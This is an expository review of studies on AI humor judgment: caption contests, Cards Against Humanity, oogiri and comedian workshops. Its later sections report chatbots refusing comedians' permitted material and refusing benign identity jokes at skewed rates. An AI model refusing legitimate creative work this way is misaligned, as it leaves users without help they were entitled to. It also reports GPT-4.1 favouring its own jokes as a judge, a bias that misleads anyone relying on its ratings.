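In the matching task, the model chooses which of five captions was a finalist for a given cartoon. The other four were finalists for other cartoons. In one example, people are drinking from enormous coffee mugs, and the right caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To choose it, the model has to recognize that the mugs are unusually large and infer that they would need a lot of milk.

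Random guessing would score 20%. The best image model of the time, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, scored 62.3%, and three people scored 94.0%. GPT-4 scored 84.5% in 2023, but it read descriptions of the cartoons written by people instead of seeing the cartoons themselves.

Models have since improved at reading the cartoons themselves. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3% from the images, above the 53.0% scored by 21 non-experts in the same study but below the earlier 94.0% scored by three people. Two of those three were among the researchers and the third knew the project, which may partly explain why they scored higher than the non-experts.

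The second task comes closer to predicting taste. The model sees two captions for the same cartoon and has to say which one did better in the contest. In some pairs, the better caption was one of the editors' finalists. In others, it was an entry that the crowd had rated highly. Hessel and colleagues scored the two kinds of pair separately:

| | Editors' choices | Crowd's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
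| T5, captions only | 64.5% | 59.4% |
| T5, captions and description of the cartoon | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, captions and description | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| People, captions and cartoon | 64.6% | 83.7% |

The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older language model, for the task. Without any information about the cartoon, it predicted the editors' choices as well as the three people did. Adding a description of the cartoon improved its score by only one point for the editors' choices and three for the crowd's, so it must have relied mostly on the captions' wording. This is plausible, since *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) had already found that simple features, such as negative sentiment, references to people and similarity to other entries, help identify the funniest captions.

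For the third task, judges compared GPT-4's explanations of 130 captioned cartoons with those written by one of the researchers. All three judges preferred the human explanation in 39 cases and GPT-4's in 8. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption one of them complains about modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the complaint was about the hole rather than the cave. This mistake is a misunderstanding of the joke, which more information about readers' taste wouldn't correct.

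### What the ratings added

Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions, about 110 per caption on average. The contest's software shows promising captions more often to find the best ones quickly, so the ranking of captions further down the list is less certain.

To test models, the researchers paired captions from a contest's top ten with captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009. GPT-4 picked the higher-ranked caption about 67% of the time, and paid crowd workers about 61%. A former *New Yorker* cartoon editor scored 94%, but compared groups of ten captions, which is much easier. A judge who is right on 70% of single pairs will be right on about 95% of group comparisons if the judge's errors on individual captions are independent.

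The workers' low score doesn't necessarily mean they are poor judges of other people. Suppose 61% of readers prefer one caption to another. A model that names the majority's favorite always gets this pair right, while people who report their own taste get it right 61% of the time. A model could therefore beat most individuals by learning what is popular, without having a better sense of humor.

Instructions can also leave it unclear whether a model should give its own opinion or predict what readers preferred. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) prompts the model to choose the caption it thinks people found funnier. Many tests just tell the model to choose the funnier caption, so it may lose a point for a reasonable opinion that differs from readers' preferences.

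Models' preferences can differ sharply from people's. When GPT-4 compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with the top ten of several thousand human entries, it preferred Claude's 54% of the time. Crowd workers preferred Claude's 34% of the time, and the former editor 1.6%. Anyone relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that Claude could match the best human entries.

### One good caption in a longer list

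Scores of about 70% on pairs leave little room to measure progress, because guessing already gives 50% and tastes differ, so even a very good judge will not reach 100%. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks meant to be difficult for models that had nearly perfect scores on many tasks in an older set. In its caption task, the model must find the one top-ten caption among captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009.

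We can use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much harder it is to pick the best of ten captions than the better of two. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs, the better caption has odds of 7 to 3 against any one weaker caption. Among ten captions, nine of them equally weak, the judge would pick the best one with probability (7/3) / (7/3 + 9), or about 21%, compared with 10% for guessing. To pick the best caption half the time, the judge would need to be right on 90% of pairs. A score of 21% on lists of ten may therefore reflect the same ability as 70% on pairs.

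The list format also leaves errors in the cartoon descriptions. The task uses descriptions written by GPT-4o, and a later check of 379 such descriptions found mistakes in 23.5%. In one cartoon, a snake is swallowing a calf-like animal while another snake looks on, but GPT-4o described a turtle and a snake. A model given the wrong description has little chance of understanding why a caption is funny.

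Models have improved a great deal on the benchmark overall. The best average at its launch was 44.8%. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a leaderboard page, ranked Google's Gemma 4 31B first of nine models, with 74.4%. These figures combine all 23 tasks, most of which have nothing to do with humor, so a model could do well overall and still choose captions badly. No one appears to have published separate caption scores for the leading models of late 2026.

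### Learning the crowd's taste

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the descriptions and tried to find out why models did poorly on pairs. A model might misperceive the cartoon, misunderstand the joke or not know what the raters like. The researchers tried to fix each problem in turn, using 279 cartoons for training and examples and 100 others for testing.

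Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of both captions by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised it to 76%. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. A humor expert judged more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations good, so GPT-4o usually had good explanations of both captions and still picked the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

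Next, the researchers told the model whose taste to adopt. They tried nine roles, including a lawyer, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. GPT-4o did best in the role of a female lawyer, with six more correct answers out of 200 than with no role, but that difference could easily be chance. The Mankoff role made no difference.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from the 279 training cartoons, along with the crowd's choice in each pair. Its accuracy on new cartoons rose to 79.4% without explanations and 82.4% with them. Five experts averaged 78% on a smaller set of pairs, and Mankoff scored 85%.

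Zhou and colleagues report the starting point as 67.3%, which makes the gain from fine-tuning 15 points. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scores about 76% with much the same prompt, so the gain may be only about 6 points. Either gain is larger than that from better descriptions or explanations. This suggests that GPT-4o mainly lacked information about the raters' taste, and that a few thousand examples could supply much of it.

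But GPT-4o may have learned only surface patterns, such as a preference for short captions. T5 predicted the editors' choices 64.5% of the time from wording alone. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning GPT-4o without the cartoon descriptions or explanations and measuring how much of the gain remained.

A model that could predict an audience's taste from a description of the audience would be more impressive. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as 20 simulated people for each of 49 contests. With only short demographic descriptions, the majority answer matched the crowd's choice in 25 contests, about what guessing would give. It matched in 29 when the model received long, invented life stories instead.

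That difference is too small to mean much, but the share of individual answers that went to the winning caption also rose, from 52.0% to 59.8%, which is unlikely to be chance. Richer descriptions of people may therefore help a little, though much less than the crowd's past choices helped GPT-4o. The two studies used different models and pairs, however.

### Learning how captions work

Vural and colleagues focused on the joke itself. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can process images, using a method that follows the incongruity-resolution account of humor.

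The training has three stages. The model first reads discussions and guides by people who write captions. It then imitates worked examples, most of which another model wrote by following a template that describes the scene, identifies what is odd, and checks which caption resolves it. In one example, a giant amoeba sits in an airplane seat, and the right caption has a passenger complain that the amoeba should have bought two seats, even if he is single-celled. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for choosing the right caption. If it chooses correctly, it can receive extra rewards for mentioning the important parts of the picture and for writing well about the joke.

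The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved its matching accuracy from 56.0% to 69.3%. This gain probably reflects a better grasp of the cartoons, because only one of the five captions belongs to the picture, so the raters' taste hardly matters. On a different collection of two-panel comics, the smallest model's accuracy at choosing a comic's underlying message rose from 43% to 75%, which knowledge of *New Yorker* readers can't easily explain.

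On pairs from the 2022 tasks, the largest model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 76.1%, well above o3's 62.9%. On pairs drawn from the crowd's rankings, however, it improved much less. The table compares it with the other results on such pairs:

| | Top 10 against ranks 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B before training | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen 72B after training | 62.6% | 50.9% |
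| o3 | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the crowd's choices | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| 21 non-experts | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |

The results in the first three rows and for the non-experts come from Vural and colleagues. The rest come from Zhou and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o corrected descriptions instead of images, so the comparison is rough. Still, the trained Qwen model did no better than guessing on the closer pairs, where both captions usually make sense and the difference is mostly a matter of taste. Fine-tuning on the crowd's choices brought GPT-4o to the experts' level on those pairs.

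It is less clear that learning to reason about incongruity caused the improvement. Vural and colleagues call the worked examples the main source of improvement, but their results for the smallest model don't support this:

| Training of the smallest model | Matching | Pairs from the 2022 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Worked examples only | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.7% | 59.0% |
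| All three stages | 59.7% | 64.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain on matching. On pairs, the full combination did clearly better than any single stage, so the reading and worked examples seem to have helped. Reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for agreeing with the crowd about which caption was better, so the higher score on pairs reflects both understanding the jokes and learning the crowd's taste.

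Humor theory may be more useful for writing captions than for predicting ratings. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 raters gave captions from a theory-based method an average of 3.51 out of 5 on one set of cartoons, compared with 3.11 for the next best method.

### Whose taste, and how much is memory?

Contest entrants, editors and online raters are different audiences. Entrants want to impress the editors, who may value originality, while raters may prefer a joke they get at once. Vural and colleagues had an expert caption writer from their own team try each type of question. The expert got every question right when the answer was a finalist, but only 60% when it came from the crowd's top ten and 40% on the closer pairs.

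They attribute this to the difference between editorial and popular taste. But there were only 15 questions of each type, so the last two scores amount to nine and six correct answers. The five experts in the other study did much better with the crowd's rankings. The 2022 results are stronger evidence that the audiences differ, because the same three people predicted the crowd's choices far better than the editors'.

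All these tasks also test whether a model can predict the average taste of a large group. Someone telling a joke to a friend has to predict one person's reaction, and may know that this friend hates puns. A model could pick the crowd's favorite from every pair of captions and still be unable to adjust to that friend's taste.

The format also makes scores hard to compare. CLIP's 62.3% on matching is 53% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while GPT-4o's 67.3% on pairs is only 35% of the way. A perfect score may also be out of reach. Mankoff got 85% on the easier pairs, and the best expert got 68% on the closer ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from noise in the rankings, since many captions have similar average ratings.

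Memorization is harder to rule out. The magazine publishes its finalists and winners, and people discuss them online, so models have probably seen many of them in training, but hardly anyone reprints the caption ranked 1,004th. A model could therefore choose the better caption by recognizing it, without judging either joke. Vural and colleagues kept their test cartoons out of the text for their first stage of training, but they couldn't control what Qwen had been trained on before that. They also point out that OpenAI's models may have seen more of this kind of humor through the company's partnership with the magazine's publisher.

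GPT-4o scored only 67.3% on the crowd's rankings before fine-tuning, so memory can't have helped much there. It could matter more for newer and larger models, and for tests that use the editors' finalists. The contest still runs every week, so researchers could avoid the problem by testing models only on cartoons published after the models' training data ends.

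## Cards Against Humanity: models agree with each other more than with people

The caption contest averages the opinions of many readers. *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game full of crude and offensive jokes, lets researchers compare a model's choice with one person's. A black card has a sentence with a gap, such as a rule that bans something from airplanes, and players fill the gap with a white card, such as "Goblins" or "The right amount of cocaine". In the ordinary game, one player, called the Card Czar, judges which of the others' cards is funniest, so a good player chooses with that judge in mind. In an online version, a single player sees one black card and ten white cards and picks the funniest white card.

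For *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (April 2026) gave 4,947 of these online rounds to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were fine and asked them to pick the funniest card without reasoning first. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order the second time.

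The models matched the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Claude matched most often, and GPT and DeepSeek least often. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds depending on the pair. After the reshuffle, they chose the same card again in 49.5% (GPT) to 63.3% (Grok) of rounds. Fettach and colleagues conclude that leading models have partly converged on a shared sense of humor that differs from people's.

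The prompt asked for the model's own favorite, not for a prediction of the player's choice. The study therefore compares tastes, and a model could do badly on it but still be good at predicting what someone else finds funny.

### Position and topic

A model with no position preference would choose each of the ten positions in the list about 10% of the time. All five models favored some positions over others. DeepSeek chose the third card far too often, Grok favored the last card, and Claude favored the early ones. GPT and Gemini had weaker preferences.

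Position bias makes a model less consistent, because reshuffling puts a different card in the favored position. But position bias can't explain why the models agreed with one another, because Fettach and colleagues compared one model's choices under one order of the cards with another model's choices under a different order. Two models that always chose the third card would agree only about 10% of the time.

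The models also differed from the players in the topics they favored. Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek chose cards about bodily functions and other gross-out humor 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for the players. These four also chose more cards about sex (29% to 38%, compared with 24%). GPT was close to the players on gross-out humor (24%) but chose fewer cards about sex (15%). All five models chose fewer cards about politics and society (6% to 8%, compared with 14%) and about identity, such as race, gender or disability (3% to 5%, compared with 10%).

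Fettach and colleagues suspect safety training is responsible. This is plausible for politics and identity, where developers want their models to be careful, but general caution would not explain why four of the models chose sexual cards more often than people did. Another model labeled the topics, and the researchers checked only some of its labels.

To see how far these two biases could account for the choices, the researchers built a simple statistical stand-in, or surrogate, for each model. It gives every white card a score based only on its topics and its place in the list, and never sees the black card. The chance that it assigns to a card is

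e^(the card's score) / (the sum of e^score over all ten cards)

If one card scores 1 and the other nine score 0, for example, the first has a 23% chance and each of the others about 9%. The researchers fitted the scores on 80% of the rounds and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Choices the surrogate predicted |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.4% |
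| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% |

For comparison, Grok matched its own earlier choice 63.3% of the time. A program that doesn't use the joke's setup therefore gets about halfway from guessing to Grok's consistency with itself. For GPT, the program gets less than a fifth of the way from guessing to GPT's consistency with itself.

The setup also helps surprisingly little in predicting people's choices, so we can't conclude from this that models ignore the setup and people don't. *Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) studied about 300,000 earlier rounds of the online game. A program given only the white cards predicted 20.4% of players' choices, and one also given the black card did no better. Players liked short, crude cards and avoided obscure ones, such as a card about the significance of eyes in *King Lear*. They also seemed to favor cards in the center of the screen. Some white cards did win more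 often than usual when paired with a particular black card, such as "Dying" as the answer to what makes life worth living, but these pairings had little effect on the overall predictions.

The surrogates predicted the choices of Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini much better than Ofer and Shahaf's programs predicted people's. However, each surrogate had to predict the choices of only one model, while the human choices came from many players with different tastes. A surrogate trained on thousands of rounds played by one person might predict that person's choices just as well.

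### One player's taste and the crowd's

The same difference affects the study's main finding. Suppose in every round, 19% of players choose the most popular card and 9% choose each of the other nine. A model that predicts the crowd perfectly would always choose the most popular card, so it would agree with a copy of itself every time but match an individual player 19% of the time.

Two players in this example agree even less often, about 11% of the time. They both choose the favorite with probability 0.19², and they both choose the same one of the other nine cards with probability 9 × 0.09². The model therefore matches people more often than they match one another, even though its sense of humor is exactly that of the average player. So even if models agree with each other much more often than with people, that isn't enough to show that they have an alien sense of humor.

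The comparison with popular cards is stronger evidence. Fettach and colleagues calculated how often each white card had won in 84,110 other rounds, then, in each test round, chose the card with the best record. This rule ignores the black card, but it matched the player's choice 19.11% of the time, more often than any of the models. A more elaborate program that also used the black card reached 19.77%. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), a study of people and AI writing memes, suggests that models learn the kinds of humor with the broadest appeal because those appear most often in their training data. If the models had simply been choosing the most popular cards, they should have done at least as well as the popularity rule.

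The shortfall is small for Claude, at about one point. Part of the models' shortfall can be explained by the popularity rule's record of how these cards had done with players, which the models did not have. When Ofer and Shahaf tested a trained program on white cards it had never seen, it predicted only 14.6% of choices, which is within the models' range.

Position bias and random sampling can make a model's choices inconsistent, which also lowers its score. In the example above, a model that shared the crowd's taste but chose the favorite in only three quarters of rounds would match 16.5% of players. But inconsistency would not explain why all five models chose so few cards about politics and identity, so there does seem to be some real difference in taste.

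The size of that difference depends on how often people agree with one another. Fettach and colleagues could not measure this because the data contain only one player's choice per round. If 46% of players chose the favorite card in a typical round and 6% chose each of the other cards, two players would agree 24% of the time. A match rate of 18% would be poor in that case, but good if two players agreed only 11% of the time.

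Researchers who study how people judge faces measure this by asking each person to rate the same faces twice, then comparing how well people agree with themselves and with others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with the same person's later ratings but only 0.37 with other people's, so much of that judgment is personal taste. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so people mostly shared a standard. Repeating the card study this way would require several players to each judge the same rounds twice.

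Other research suggests that personal taste matters in humor. Across five studies with between 118 and 54,905 participants, *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* found that differences between listeners explained more of the variation in funniness ratings than differences between jokes. A summary of this research, *Why do people laugh?*, adds that the match between the joke and the listener's taste mattered most and the joke's quality least.

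A model could also closely match some group of players without this showing in its average score. Fettach and colleagues checked this for the 824 players they could identify, using the gender, politics, race and other details that some had provided. They found no sign of large differences between groups, though the groups were too small to reveal modest ones. They did not group players by taste in humor, which might be more informative.

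Models can compare well with people in studies that also measure how much people agree with each other. Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, asked seven professional joke writers to rate how funny typical American adults would find 80 short texts. The average correlation between two writers' ratings was 0.50. GPT-5.1's answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined ratings of three of the writers.

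This comparison makes the model look better than it otherwise would. Combining several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, and the three writers agreed with one another unusually well (0.72 on average). About a quarter of the texts were also ordinary remarks, which are easy to tell apart from jokes. But the prompt asked about a typical audience instead of the model's own taste, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 did so much better here than GPT-5.2 did in the card game.

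### Predicting another model's choices

Winter and Lakhany's *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (August 2026) reports an experiment closer to the ordinary game, in which a player has to please a judge. GPT-4o was the judge, Claude Opus 4.5 was the player, and no people took part.

They used a family edition of the game, so that refusals to discuss offensive cards would not affect the results. Each question offered two white cards for one black card. For a sleepover after Mom has gone to bed, for example, one of the options was "Playing trumpet for the Mayor". Winter and Lakhany put every pair of their 32 white cards with each of 11 black cards, in both orders, and discarded the pairs for which a model's choice depended on the order. Then they kept only the questions on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, and asked these again and again until both models' answers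 were stable. This left 244 questions. They set aside 97 as examples of GPT-4o's taste and tested Claude on the other 147, with increasing amounts of information:

| Information in Claude's prompt | Matches with GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|
| Choose the funnier card | 0.7% |
| Choose the card the judge is most likely to prefer | 19.0% |
| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices on the 97 examples | 72.8% |
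| The same choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

With a score of 0.7%, Claude's own taste was nearly always wrong on these questions. When the prompt told Claude to think about the judge, it changed some answers but mostly kept to its own preference. This doesn't necessarily show poor audience modelling, because models often agree about which card is funnier, and a model with no other information may do well to assume that another shares its taste. This test contains only cases where that assumption fails.

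The examples made a much larger difference, and the reasons added nearly 10 points. Winter and Lakhany suggest that Claude can infer from the reasons what GPT-4o selects for, such as absurdity or social awkwardness, and apply this to new cards. They say the result resembles theory of mind in behavior, but they don't claim that Claude represents GPT-4o's mental states.

Claude could do well on this test without understanding what GPT-4o likes. GPT-4o disagreed with Claude on every example and every test question, so Claude would score about 99% by always choosing the card it would otherwise reject. Claude may have learned this rule from the examples, which would take only some attention to GPT-4o's choices. Claude scored 82.3%, so it did not follow the rule perfectly, but it may have followed it part of the time.

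Claude could also have learned which cards GPT-4o tends to choose. The examples and the test drew on the same 32 white cards, so a card that GPT-4o had repeatedly chosen was a good guess when it came up again. The popularity rule uses the same information in the human game.

A better test would include questions on which the two models agree, so that Claude would fail if it reversed its own preference. It would also use white cards that don't appear in the examples. Winter and Lakhany propose testing the player with several judges, which would show whether it can tell their tastes apart. A human judge would make the results more relevant to real audiences. In the caption contest, GPT-4o learned from a few thousand of the crowd's choices, but nobody has shown that a model can learn one person's sense of humor from 97 choices.

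### Rating answers to a comedy game

Disagreements between models and people are easier to see when both rate jokes instead of choosing one. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. One prompt is to imagine what a taxi driver with newly awakened powers might say, and one player's answer is an offer to make the traffic jam "disappear".

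They took 200 prompts from two oogiri websites and collected eight answers to each. Three were human answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. The others included jokes by three models, a deliberately serious answer, and the top answer to a completely different prompt. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same. The table gives average funniness:

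| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human answer with an average number of votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Top answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |

The models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 could recognize a serious answer, but it rated all the human answers about the same and its own jokes higher than any of them. This kind of bias toward its own jokes matters when a model judges a joke contest. GPT-4.1 also gave fairly high ratings to answers unrelated to the prompt, and Gemini rated them even higher, at 3.29 on average.

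Part of the problem may be that the models rated one answer at a time and were generous. *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between a popular answer to a prompt and a popular answer to a different prompt. GPT-5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4 83.0%, compared with 95.0% for the majority vote of 21 crowd workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly only 62.0% of the time, so generosity probably doesn't fully explain its high ratings for irrelevant answers.

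Sakabe and colleagues also found that people's funniness ratings were associated mainly with what the paper calls empathy, while models' ratings were associated with novelty. The term "empathy" is misleading, because the raters judged how relatable an answer was, not whether its author felt or understood anyone's emotions. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, the term in the English version of the models' rating prompt is "relatability". One joke prompt told players to tear up a coupon and say a line. A popular human answer, that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!", scored 3.00 for relatability and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's answer, which asked whether the coupon now had zero calories, scored 1.25 and 0.75.

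The mix of answers probably exaggerates this contrast. People gave their lowest funniness ratings to the irrelevant answers, which are hard to relate to. GPT-4.1 gave its lowest to the serious answers, which are relatable but unoriginal. Both kinds of answer would strengthen the pattern that Sakabe and colleagues found, even if people and models weighed the qualities similarly when judging real attempts at a joke. People may also call an answer relatable because they found it funny.

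People don't always predict another audience's taste well either. Murakami and colleagues also paired popular answers with answers to the same prompt that had received no votes. The majority of crowd workers picked the popular answer in 59% of 100 pairs, compared with 65.3% for GPT-5 and 70.0% for Claude Opus 4. With so few pairs, the models' lead could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the workers differed in age and interests from the people who vote on the oogiri site.

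## Comedians at the Edinburgh Fringe: who is joking about whom

In the caption contest and the card game, a model gets almost no information about the person making the joke. A live audience, however, judges a joke partly by who is telling it. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) asked 20 professional comedians to write material with chatbots and then talk about the experience. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, a large arts festival, in August 2023, and the other ten joined online. All already used AI in their work.

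The Edinburgh group wrote with GPT-3.5, and the online group chose between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Each comedian worked alone with a chatbot for about 45 minutes, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

The comedians completed the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. It covers six qualities, such as how easily a writer can explore ideas and whether the results were worth the effort, and gives more weight to the ones the writer cares about. One of the six is how well a tool lets several people work together, which hardly matters to someone writing alone. The average score was 54.6. With only 20 people, the average for comedians like these could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 63. The Edinburgh group averaged 50 and the online group 60, but that difference could easily be chance.

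Most of the comedians enjoyed the session, but most were not proud of what they had written. The chatbots could quickly produce a rough draft or the structure of a sketch, but the comedians usually had to supply the punchlines. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The loss of variety in post-training may be part of the reason.

They also complained that the chatbots didn't take the audience into account. A joke that works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh, and one comedian said they would perform different material in India and in Britain. Part of the problem is that a model has no information about the venue or the performer unless the writer describes them. But some participants did give the model clues about the audience, and it barely used them. One set a scene in Sweden and got characters without typically Swedish names. Another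 switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, and the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi.

Mirowski and colleagues had predicted complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness, and asked about these topics in the discussions. So the study can't show how many comedians would have raised them unprompted.

### Filters and the writer's own judgment

Four of the comedians were frustrated that the chatbots wouldn't write sexually suggestive material, and three had the same trouble with offensive jokes. Another, who writes dark comedy, said the chatbot treated the material as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping.

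Comedians argued that these filters take over part of the writer's job. A comedian writes many lines that are weak, offensive or unfair, then fixes or drops them. One participant said a chatbot starts filtering lines before the writer has had a chance to explore. Another said a writer who doesn't like a line won't use it. A third thought that if there had to be filters, performers should be able to set them.

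This is a good argument for professionals, who will reread the material and answer to an audience for it. The developer of a general chatbot can't assume that users will do either, because the same request might come from a comedian, a child or someone who wants to humiliate a colleague. According to The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, a growing body of psychological research suggests that jokes demeaning a group can encourage discrimination against it. The chatbot was apparently wrong about the comedian who writes dark material, but someone in real danger could have typed similar words.

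Companies also have their own interests to protect. The goals OpenAI sets out in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) include preventing serious harm to users and others, and keeping the company's license to operate.

Mirowski and colleagues suggest that communities of comedians could agree on their own norms and adapt models to them. A separate tool for writers would avoid much of the conflict, because its developer would know roughly who was using it. Developers of public chatbots would still have to decide what the chatbot should do when a user claims to be a comedian, since anyone can claim that.

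### The same joke from a different teller

The psychologist Michael Thai found that jokes that demean a group are better received when the teller belongs to it, according to the University of Queensland's *It's only funny... if we say it* (2019). In one study, which the researchers describe in The Conversation, people saw a Facebook profile of a gay or straight man who had posted a joke about gay people. They found the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man was gay. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, which used a joke about Asian people posted by an Asian, Black or white man.

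The researchers suggest that listeners judge the teller's intention. People assume that a gay man doesn't want to hurt gay people, so they may take his joke as affectionate, or as mocking the stereotype itself. They don't assume this of a straight man. Alternatively, people may give members of a group more license to joke about it, whatever their motives. The studies did not determine which explanation is right.

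McGraw and Warren describe humor as a harmless violation. In *You Must Be Joking!*, Kant and Norman (2019) add that whether a violation seems harmless depends on how close the teller and the listener are to each other and to the subject of the joke. For example, a sighted person's joke about blind people may seem harmless to a listener who knows that the teller is close to someone blind. Power also matters. In a survey they cite, people were more likely to consider a sexist joke harassment if it came from a manager than from a coworker.

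Whether a joke works can also depend on the listener's standing in the group. Nautilus describes an instructor whose joke about lawyers failed in front of a class. One of the students, a police officer who was also a lawyer, was well known and well liked there, while the instructor was new.

None of this is in the words of the joke. If a user asks for a joke about gay people, a model that sees only the request has to guess whether the user is gay, who will hear the joke and how well the user knows them. If it guesses wrong, it may write an insult or refuse someone a joke about their own life.

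Several comedians in the workshops met such refusals. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the chatbot replied that it was committed to "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another pointed out that it had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A comedian whose show is about who decides what is politically correct said the chatbot took out the gay language. One participant had to find other ways to say "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and expected people of color to have this problem more often because such topics matter more to them.

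These reports show that the filters hindered minority comedians writing about themselves. The reports are weaker evidence that the chatbots treated groups unequally, because the requests differed in wording and nobody repeated them under controlled conditions. It is also unclear how much the comedians had told the chatbots about themselves.

Even a model that knew everything about the user would not belong to the user's group. One participant questioned whether an AI should be able to reproduce a Black comedian's voice, since that could become cultural appropriation. The objection is stronger when a chatbot tells the joke itself than when it drafts a line for a Black comedian, who decides whether to say it. An AI performer can also joke about being an AI. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) prompts an AI comedian to open with jokes that establish its identity as an AI.

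### Swapping the speaker and the target

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled comparison that the workshops lacked. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.

For the first task, they wrote 80 requests for a joke from one kind of person about another. Half were explicitly malicious, such as asking for an attack on the target for being lazy, and half were meant to be benign, such as asking for a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle. They filled in the speaker and target from 33 identities, including race, religion, wealth and profession, then swapped the two. GPT-4o judged whether each answer provided the requested joke, and agreed with a human annotator on 97% of a sample. A harmless substitute joke counted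 as a refusal.

The table shows how much more often each model refused when the speaker came from the group with more social power, in percentage points:

| Speaker and target | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
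| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

At the largest gap, Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they are not typical. For example, the average refusal rate across the models other than Grok was 73% for Christians joking about Muslims and 60% for the reverse.

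Kim and colleagues also sent the requests without naming a speaker. Their percentages imply these counts for GPT-4o when the target was Black:

| Speaker in the request | Refusals out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Not named | 67 |
| White | 75 |
| Black | 39 |

Only 40 of the 80 requests were malicious, so GPT-4o must have refused at least 27 of the 40 benign ones when the speaker's race wasn't given, and at least 35 when the speaker was white. Some of those refusals may be sensible, since a lighthearted joke by a white person about a Black person's hair can easily go wrong. But GPT-4o would usually have refused a user who asked for a harmless joke without mentioning their own race.

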